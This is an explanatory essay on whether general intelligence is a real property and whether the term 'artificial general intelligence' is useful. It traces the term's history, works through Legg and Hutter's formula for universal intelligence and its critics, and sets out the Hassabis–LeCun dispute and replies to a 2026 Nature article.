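# Is general intelligence a real property, and does the term "artificial general intelligence" help or confuse?

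## What "general intelligence" and "AGI" mean, and where the terms came from

General intelligence is the ability to solve, or learn to solve, problems across many domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this ability, usually judged by comparison with humans. Definitions differ on how many kinds of task such a machine must handle, how well it must do them, and whether it must be able to learn new ones. Psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether any mind or machine has general intelligence. They also disagree about whether "AGI" is a good name for a research goal. This is a separate question, and people who believe in general intelligence and people who doubt it can take either side.

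The disagreement about the property became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, dismissed general intelligence as nonsense and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered him on X. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with "universal intelligence" and called brains "extremely general". It is hard to tell how much of such a quarrel is about facts and how much is about words without knowing what people have meant by "general".

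### Where the words came from

The British psychologist Charles Spearman gave "general intelligence" its technical sense in 1904. He found that pupils who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor to explain this. Psychologists now call it the g factor.

Computer scientists took up the idea of generality half a century later. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, built a program called the General Problem Solver. According to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the program took a goal, broke it into subgoals, and kept breaking these down until each was small enough for a simple rule of thumb. It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To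 move three discs, the player must first get the upper two onto the spare peg, and to do that must first move the smallest, which can be done at once. The same method solved sums in which letters stand for digits, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Goertzel and Pennachin refuse to call these general problems, because "there is no learning involved", and they add that the program's rigidity limited what it could handle.

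Other broad projects followed and disappointed. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, begun in the mid-1980s, tried to write down all of human common sense by hand in a logical language. It produced a useful database, but in Goertzel and Pennachin's judgement it covered only a small part of what a mind needs to know. By then most of the field had moved to problems in single domains. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, writes in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream AI made this shift in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original aim had proved so difficult.

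The earliest known use of the full phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by the physicist Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that self-copying molecular factories and advanced AI could each set off an uncontrollable arms race. He used the phrase for AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud worried that such systems would replace people everywhere and so remove a limit on how fast a country could arm, which had always depended on people who get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent to war.

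The phrase spread after it was coined a second time, around 2002, and not from Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked it more than the other options. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Voss (2002), *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the book that appeared online that August, still gives the book's title as *Real AI*, with the new phrase in the subtitle. The book came out in 2007, and in its preface the editors said they were naming a body of work that had previously had no name.

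They chose not to use the existing names. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for much the same thing, but its opposite is "weak AI", which Goertzel thought needlessly disparaging of programs such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines really have minds. Goertzel and Pennachin pointed out that "human-level intelligence" is hard to define for a machine that is not built like a person, because humans are good at some things and poor at others. Goertzel liked "AGI" because it resembled the familiar "AI" and echoed Spearman's general factor.

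A small group of researchers were the main users of the term AGI for some years. Goertzel and Pennachin complained in 2007 that their colleagues treated such work a little like building perpetual motion machines. The group held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and its first conference in Memphis in 2008, and it has met every year since. Companies then spread the term much more widely. Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with AGI as its mission, according to TIME. OpenAI wrote the term into its Charter, a public statement of the company's principles, which The Next Web covered in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 gave AGI less prominence than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In September 2026, the company suggested that its newest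 model might already be AGI or close to it, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

### What "general" was supposed to exclude

Goertzel and Pennachin, who edited the 2007 book, wanted to set their work apart from narrow AI, meaning systems that people build or train for one kind of task, such as chess, medical diagnosis or driving. They also wanted more than a program that covered one academic subject. They observed that some programs played chess and others checked theorems in particular sorts of logic, but none was good at logical and mathematical reasoning as a whole.

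Goertzel and Pennachin only partly agreed with the many researchers who assumed that solving narrow problems one after another would make steady progress towards a complete mind. They argued that, in many cases, the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If they are right, a large collection of excellent narrow programs may still be a poor starting point for a general one.

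Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also describes the term as a reaction to the narrowing of AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she explains that some researchers thought projects like Deep Blue had made their colleagues lose sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told the magazine that the term was "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was working on trifles, and some of that work, including game-playing, later helped the whole field.

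The people who spread the term treated generality as a matter of degree and did not require a machine that could do everything. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in the same book that "human intelligence is not all that general". They held that much of it serves situations that recurred in human evolution, such as social life, vision and movement. For example, most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but far better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. Goertzel later conceded that the G in AGI was "problematic" because no real system will ever be totally general, though some can be more general than others.

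### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network's learning architecture is the way its parts connect and the rule for changing its parameters in response to error, both of which are in place before it has learned anything. Its training data is what it learns from, such as text or labeled photographs. In a typical training step, the network makes a prediction, a program measures how far the prediction was from the right answer, and the learning rule shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

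Developers also choose the curriculum, which is the material and tasks the system trains on and the order in which they appear. Just as a school teaches counting before algebra, developers may give a network easy problems before hard ones, or a large amount of web text before carefully worked solutions. Two networks with the same architecture can end up with very different abilities because their developers chose different curricula.

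Data alone never determines what a learner should conclude. The sequence 2, 4, 6 fits the rule 2*n*, where *n* is the position in the sequence, which makes the next number 8. It fits the rule 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) equally well, which makes the next number 14. A learner that answers 8 prefers simpler rules. This preference is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a learner favour some generalisations from its data over others. An architecture can also contain an inductive bias. Convolutional networks, designed for images, look for the same patterns at every position in a picture, which amounts to assuming that a cat looks the same wherever it appears. This assumption greatly reduces the data needed to learn from photographs, but it would mislead a network learning from a table whose first column holds ages and whose second holds prices.

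A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, usually with more training afterwards so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks. Given the beginning of a passage, it estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, considers this task as specific as a chess engine's but special, because predicting text well requires grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and people can then ask the model to do an open-ended range of things. The definition of narrow AI as a system for one kind of task predates such models, and it is unclear whether they fit it.

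### Breadth, learning and the untrained learner

Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can handle, and level is how well it does each of them. Musser writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In 2010 Goertzel proposed separate formal measures for the generality of an intelligence and its degree. People tend to conflate the two in everyday talk, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean an intelligence far above the human level. Breadth also depends on how one sorts tasks into kinds. A calculator can do more different sums than anyone could write down, and it is narrow only because people count all sums as the same kind of task.

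A system may also be able to do a task without being able to learn new ones. The General Problem Solver could solve its puzzles but did not improve with practice. A clever teenager, by contrast, knows little but learns quickly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this example in a November 2025 interview. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that "a human being is not an AGI" because people know far too little and rely on learning as they go. Even a superintelligent 15-year-old, Sutskever said, would not know very much. Ranking minds by what they can do today would put a language model with broad knowledge far above that teenager, but ranking them by what they could learn in a new job might reverse the order. Voss chose learning in 2002, when he defined general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Published definitions vary so much on this point that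 Goldfeder and colleagues made learning versus doing one axis of their map of definitions, with the other being the range of tasks, from every possible problem down to those of economic interest (summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*).

People also use "general" to describe both a learner before training and the system that training produces. A neural network trained only on records of chess games becomes a narrow chess player, while a network of the same design trained on text from the web can converse about law, cookery and chess. The trained systems differ greatly in breadth, even though the untrained learner was equally general in both cases. Hassabis was referring to the learner in his reply to LeCun. As The Decoder quotes him, he conceded that any finite system must specialise to some extent in whatever it is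 learning, but he described generality as an architecture's ability, in theory, to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the extreme case of a general learner, is a mathematical description of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation, and Goertzel and Pennachin noted in 2007 that the idea had not yet led to practical algorithms. A large language model, by contrast, can have very broad abilities even though its training is over. Developers commonly fix a model's parameters before they release it, so anything it picks up afterwards has to come from the text in front of it or from notes it can consult.

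### Two definitions of AGI

In their preface, Goertzel and Pennachin loosely describe AGI as AI systems that have some self-understanding and control over themselves and can "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts". Such systems must also be able to learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. In OpenAI's Charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value.

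Both definitions call for breadth, which Goertzel and Pennachin measure by variety and OpenAI by a share of the economy. OpenAI also requires a system to outperform humans, while Goertzel and Pennachin don't set a level relative to humans. They do require learning, which the Charter's definition leaves out. Because the problems they care about include ones that nobody foresaw when the system was made, part of its generality has to lie in its ability to learn. OpenAI's wording concerns only what the working system can do.

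Two imaginary machines show how these definitions differ. Suppose a company combined thousands of specialist programs, one for each occupation, into a system that runs on its own and outperforms people at most paid work but never learns anything further. It would be AGI by the Charter's definition but not by Goertzel and Pennachin's. (Paid work keeps changing, so a system unable to learn might soon fall behind. Learning would then be a practical necessity for OpenAI's kind of AGI, but still not part of the definition.) Now suppose another company built a machine that can take up any trade and understands its own limits, but never becomes better than a mediocre apprentice. It could count as AGI under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, but not under OpenAI's. Ordinary people are in much the same position as this second machine, since they can learn many things but outperform others at very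 few of them.

OpenAI has not kept to a single wording either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of economic value. "Generally" could refer to breadth or mean "on the whole", and a system might meet the description on one reading but not the other.

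## The case that general intelligence is a real property

Engineers can use a definition of AGI as a goal without settling whether general intelligence exists. People who believe it exists have offered a mathematical definition, an argument about what brains and computers can learn in principle, and evidence from the behaviour of language models.

### A formula for general intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, made the most exact proposal. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared ten definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and found that nearly all described an individual pursuing goals in surroundings it doesn't fully know and has to adapt to. They condensed this into their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

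To make the sentence mathematical, Legg and Hutter treat every problem as an exchange of signals. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The observation is how the coins land, and the player wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this scheme.

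Their formula for the intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
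- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent with this inductive bias will do well by their measure. An agent that learns quickly will also do well, because the cap on total reward means that the rewards on offer must eventually dwindle, leaving little for a slow learner to gain once it has learned what to do.

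Legg and Hutter tested the formula against intuition by ranking some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. A better one keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. It fails in an environment that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", because it doesn't remember its own last move, so an agent with a slightly longer memory ranks above it. An agent that also looks two steps ahead ranks higher still, since it can learn to climb a slide that gives no reward on the way up but a large one on the way down. Deep Blue ranks below even the agent with the table. It plays chess very well, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight in the formula, and Deep Blue misses the simplest patterns everywhere else.

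AIXI has the highest possible score, since Hutter designed it to maximise this kind of total. People's ranking is much less clear. Legg and Hutter observe that much of the human brain is set up to process signals from human senses, and they wonder whether people would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. So the formula defines "general intelligence" precisely, but it does not establish that people have a lot of it.

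Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested an approximate test, in which a computer would generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by the length of the program that produced the environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter did not think the difficulty of calculating the score counted against the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, and they keep this definition even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity.

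### The choice of reference machine

A more serious objection concerns the weights, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A program that sets up a game of chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs whose length they count.

A toy case with three environments and two agents shows how much this choice can matter. Agent A earns the full reward in environment 1 and nothing in environments 2 and 3, while agent B does the reverse.

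| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Complexity on machine X | Weight on X | Complexity on machine Y | Weight on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 3 bits | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 bit | 0.5 |

On machine X, agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent, even though it can cope with only one of the three environments. Machine Y reverses the environments' complexities, so A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which makes B more intelligent although neither agent has changed.

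The choice of reference machine matters less in other uses of complexity, K. Any reference machine can imitate any other with a translating program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. If an object's shortest description is a million bits long, a 100-bit translator hardly matters. But in the formula for universal intelligence, K is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

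Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that if the machine can be chosen freely, AIXI's score can be brought as close to zero as desired. They construct an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent takes AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it takes any other. They then choose a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the highest possible score on some machine. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

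The choice of reference machine also matters inside the agent, because AIXI needs its own to decide which environments to expect. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" AIXI whose machine makes it expect zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed routine. It keeps to the routine as long as doing so yields a little reward, so it never discovers that this expectation is false.

The obvious defence is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. They report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but his method gave no answer. One could instead require short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. This test is also weak in one direction, because by Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic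 machine that ignores every alternative unless the routine's expected reward falls below one thousandth needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine.

Defenders can't rely on a really general agent to come out ahead whatever the weights, although one could do so on both machines. Suppose that agent C earns 0.9 in each of the three environments. It scores about 0.79 on both machines, beating A and B. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other.

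So no agent is the most general in an absolute sense, and any comparison depends on which environments count and how much. This weakens the idea of *universal* intelligence more than it weakens the claim that some agents are more general than others across environments that people have reason to care about, such as those that resemble the actual world. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes roughly this position. It supports the attempt to measure intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Leike and Hutter still think that AIXI may serve as a "gold standard", but only relative to a choice of machine.

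### What a brain could learn in principle

Hassabis drew on a different kind of universality when he answered LeCun, who denies that even people have general intelligence. The Decoder quotes his claim that "the human brain (and AI foundation models) are approximate Turing Machines". Foundation models, which include most large language models, are large networks that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. Turing showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if it first reads a description of it. A person with a pencil and enough paper can also imitate any Turing machine by following its rules one at a time. Brains and computers are only approximate Turing machines because their memory is limited.

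If Hassabis is right, a human being with the instructions, unlimited paper and unlimited time can carry out any computable procedure. But an ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense, and so was the computer that ran the General Problem Solver. A laptop with no software on it could run any program, but it will never learn anything. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raises a related worry in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He notes that a universal machine usually runs a procedure much more slowly than a machine built for it, so if intelligence includes speed, the universal machine may be much less intelligent. The intelligence might even lie in the instructions rather than in the machine that follows them.

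Hassabis's stronger claim is that such an architecture can in principle *learn* anything computable, which requires finding the right procedure from examples. In theory, it could do this by trying every possible program in order of length until one fits. But there are about 10^30 programs of just 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Even then, the program it found might fit only the examples so far, like the rival rules for 2, 4, 6. To succeed with limited data and time, a learner needs an inductive bias that suits the problem, which being a Turing machine does not provide.

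Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, appeal to a similar fact about neural networks. They write that a network can learn to approximate any computable function to any desired accuracy from example inputs and outputs. This is a good answer to critics who think neural networks cannot reason even in principle. It leaves open how many examples the network would need, how large it would have to be, and whether training would find the right parameters in a reasonable time.

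Legg and Hutter rejected eventual success as a standard of intelligence. They argued that someone who solves a problem at once may have met it before, and that solving it in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, since blindly trying a vast number of solutions might work. They wanted to measure how fast an agent adapts. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an online essay, makes the same distinction with an example from computing. Random search will eventually find any entry in a finite list, but if the list is sorted, a program can find the entry far sooner by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half. The essay uses AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", and most of the dispute is about the word "efficient".

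Unlimited computing power would not remove the problem either. AIXI has it by definition, but Leike and Hutter's dogmatic AIXI stays ignorant forever because it never tries anything new. They trace this to a lack of time to explore, because an agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start using what it knows before it knows much. A researcher can add a component that forces the agent to explore, and it will then do nearly as well as possible on average in the long run, whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter add that this agent must take steps it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet the long-run standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since nothing it does after that could improve its rewards.

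Hassabis remarks that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering have invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is better evidence for human generality than the comparison with Turing machines because, unlike the theorem about those machines, it concerns learning with limited data in limited time. It suggests that the brain's evolved biases suit a far wider range of problems than the ones that shaped it. But people invented chess for people to play and enjoy, and a list of human achievements leaves out whatever people can't do or even notice. The evidence supports a broad ability to learn, but it can't show that this ability extends to everything computable.

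### Judging machines as people judge one another

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue mostly from what language models do. In 2023 they claimed that models such as ChatGPT and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI. They compared the models to the 1945 ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count five ways in which large language models are general. The models can discuss any topic that people have written about online. They perform many kinds of task, such as summarising, translating and explaining. Some versions can handle images and sound as well as text. They converse in dozens of languages and can translate between pairs of languages without having seen example translations for those pairs. They also take instructions for new tasks, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig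 find especially significant. For example, a user can invent the word "equiantonyms", define it as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. The model will attempt the task even though its designers never thought of it. Researchers call this ability to pick up a task from the prompt in-context learning.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see a real break between narrow and general systems, though they think of general intelligence as a scorecard with many entries, not a yes-or-no matter. On their account, even a system trained on several tasks at once is narrow, because engineers chose those tasks in advance. A frontier language model can do nearly any information task that people can do, as long as someone can put the task and its answer into words and measure the result. These conditions exclude a lot, including most manual work, which they say "remains a major challenge"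 for AI.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig then ask why so few people agreed with them. Some critics, such as the linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, believe that real reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, which are not built into a network trained on text. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide such criticisms into empirical predictions that a certain method will never work, which a good test can disprove, and prescriptive demands that a system be built in a certain way to count as intelligent. They reject the prescriptive demands because they think passing a suitable test should be enough, and if it is not, one should improve the test. They also want to leave consciousness out, since nobody knows how to detect it and it would not alter measured performance.

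Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placing the claim in a long line of failed announcements going back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky apparently believed that a summer's work could solve computer vision. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called it "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but they don't show which of the five kinds of generality the models lacked.

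Agüera y Arcas has not withdrawn the claim. In September 2026 he told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it opens the way to broader abilities. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. Two veterans of the AGI movement disagreed with him. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, and would not need to take in the whole internet. Showing that models can do many different things cannot answer this objection, because it is about how efficiently they learn. Goertzel had been using OpenAI's latest model, Astra, and found that it was faster than him but did only things he could have done himself.

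### The argument in *Nature* and the replies to it

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published the most prominent version of the behavioural case in *Nature* in February 2026. Johnson, who covered the piece for the University of California, where all four work in fields from philosophy to computer science, reports that the journal invited it. The four begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but argue that people can still recognise clear cases, since human beings plainly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

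The main principle for Chen and his colleagues is fairness, meaning that the same kind of evidence should count for machines as for people. People infer understanding in one another from conversation, behaviour and success at problems, without looking inside anyone's head, and no single test settles the matter. According to Daily Nous's summary of the article, Chen and his colleagues find that current language models qualify as generally intelligent on this basis, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

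Much of their article answers objections. Some critics say that language models have no model of the world, but they reply that having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. Other critics say that the models lack goals of their own. Chen and his colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted and would still have been intelligent if its answers were accurate. They don't accept that intelligence needs a body, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They acknowledge that models invent facts, but note that people also confidently assert false memories. They also argue that needing far more data than a child doesn't make a model's resulting ability inferior, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year.

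Philosophers criticized several of these answers in the comments at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the article defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. If controlling a body is among the cognitive tasks people perform, the alien on the radio may be intelligent without being generally intelligent by the article's definition. Will Conner, who said he was no expert, suggested that general intelligence might require a system to carry knowledge from one domain to another, to form new goals when its situation changes, and to pursue them flexibly. He thought the comparison with the oracle did not address this view at all. His objection is fair, because the oracle shows at most that something can be intelligent without goals of its own, and Chen and his colleagues needed to show that it can be *generally*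 intelligent.

Elisa Freschi objected to the answers about errors and data. She argued that language models make quite different mistakes from people, so it is misleading to treat both as the same kind of lapse. She also thought the huge gap in data between a child and a model suggests that the child recognises patterns while the model relies on quantity. That may go too far, since another commenter, David Duffy, doubted that needing more data proves a different kind of process. But the chess comparison does depend on judging a system by what it can do now. If general intelligence is the ability to learn, as Voss defines it, then it matters a great deal whether mastery took one year or ten.

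Tim Maudlin challenged the principle of fairness itself. He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. When people infer intelligence in one another, they also rely on knowing that the other person has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone. He compared this to a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. In his view, considering how engineers made a language model is a proper use of evidence rather than bias.

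In 2007, Legg and Hutter considered the philosopher Ned Block's version of the look-up table and accepted that a gigantic table of answers would count as intelligent if it could succeed in a wide range of environments, however it worked inside. Anyone who uses "general intelligence" only for an ability to perform can say the same. The look-up table is a harder problem for Chen and his colleagues, because they treat behaviour as evidence of understanding, and the same behaviour can be strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in another. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede this about exams. They write that a person who passes a well-made law exam is very probably competent at a range of related work, but that a model's pass is weaker evidence because developers often tune models narrowly to the type of question in the exam.

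No actual language model is a complete look-up table, however. Maudlin accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe and says his point is about the concept of intelligence. When a real system solves problems unlike anything in its training data, that is therefore good evidence that it has *some* ability to generalise, and the evidence is stronger when the problems are newer. But the system could still be using either one general method or many narrow ones.

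In a passage of the *Nature* article that Easwaran quotes, Chen and his colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence, which is the point in dispute. They call the opposite view "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Their argument could persuade someone who already believes in human general intelligence that machines now share it, but it gives LeCun no reason to believe in general intelligence.

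## The case that no intelligence is general

LeCun rejected general intelligence before his quarrel with Hassabis. He explained his reasons in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, where he called human intelligence "nothing like general".

LeCun's main example was a thought experiment about sight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either active or inactive, so that the brain receives a million bits at a time. Now suppose a surgeon cuts a newborn child's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the signals among the fibres, always in the same way. The device destroys no information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun predicts that the child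 would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain's wiring, like a convolutional network's, builds in the assumption that nearby points belong together, and LeCun counts this as specialisation.

Nobody has performed this operation, so the result is only a prediction. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a program could still work out from the scrambled signal which fibres belong together, by recording which ones tend to be active at the same time. If LeCun is right, a human brain would do badly at this problem even though it has plenty of structure and another kind of learner could solve it.

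LeCun also argues from the number of functions a visual system could be asked to compute. His example is a visual system trained to answer yes or no, depending on whether a certain pattern is present. With three bits of input there are 2^3 = 8 inputs, and 2^8 = 256 ways of sorting them into yes and no. With a million bits there are 2^1,000,000 inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them. (In the transcript, LeCun gives the smaller of these two numbers, but the larger one strengthens his argument.) The visual cortex can compute a tiny fraction of these functions, so LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

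LeCun thinks people don't notice that their intelligence isn't general because they can't imagine the tasks they are missing. Physicists describe a gas with a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and lump the motions of the individual molecules together as heat. LeCun suggests that those motions may have a strong structure that humans can't perceive. People seem general to themselves, he said, because they are "general of all the things that we can apprehend".

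Fridman objected that this was "an argument against the word general", and that people's ability to learn in so many domains was still impressive. Columbia Engineering reports that LeCun told an audience at Columbia University that he hates the term AGI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called it "kind of a misnomer". Both times he proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead.

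### Is the world champion any good at chess?

LeCun and three other researchers developed the argument in a February 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two things people may mean when they call human beings general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can already do a great variety of things, such as planning, walking, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in anything they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess.

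Goldfeder and colleagues dispute the claim about ordinary adults by suggesting that we ask one to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They also appeal to Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for computers, while the reverse is true of chess. They attribute this to evolution, which made people good at what their survival depended on. So a task that feels simple may be very hard, and the tasks people find easy are a poor guide to the full range of possible tasks.

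They answer the claim about specialising by arguing that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for. They ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is "actually any good at chess". He is good by human standards but not compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. The Decoder reports that LeCun gave the reason on another podcast. Choosing a move well means searching a branching tree of possible continuations, and people don't have enough memory to search it broadly.

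The Carlsen example is about level more than breadth. Carlsen plays worse than a machine, but he learned the game, and he can also speak, read and tie his shoes. Chess is also an awkward example for the view that human adaptation stays within its evolved range, because our ancestors' survival didn't depend on playing it. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore have to say that people can't adapt to such tasks "at a high level", and their argument then depends on how high that level has to be. Echolocation, which they mention in passing, is a better example. Some blind people learn a rough form of it by clicking their tongues, but no amount of practice lets them navigate by sound as well as a bat does.

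Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the usual reasoning is circular. People define generality by the range of things humans do, and then find that humans are general. The same method would show that bats are general if we defined generality by what bats do. This is a fair objection to the definition that Chen and his colleagues used in *Nature*, but it doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula or Voss's definition, neither of which mentions people.

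Blind spots would explain why people felt general even if they were not, but this argument can't show how large the blind spots are. People have also found ways to detect some of them. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or picture a million-bit function, but physicists have built instruments that detect ultraviolet light, and mathematicians can count million-bit functions, as LeCun did. Part of the disagreement is whether to credit these discoveries to the human mind or to its tools.

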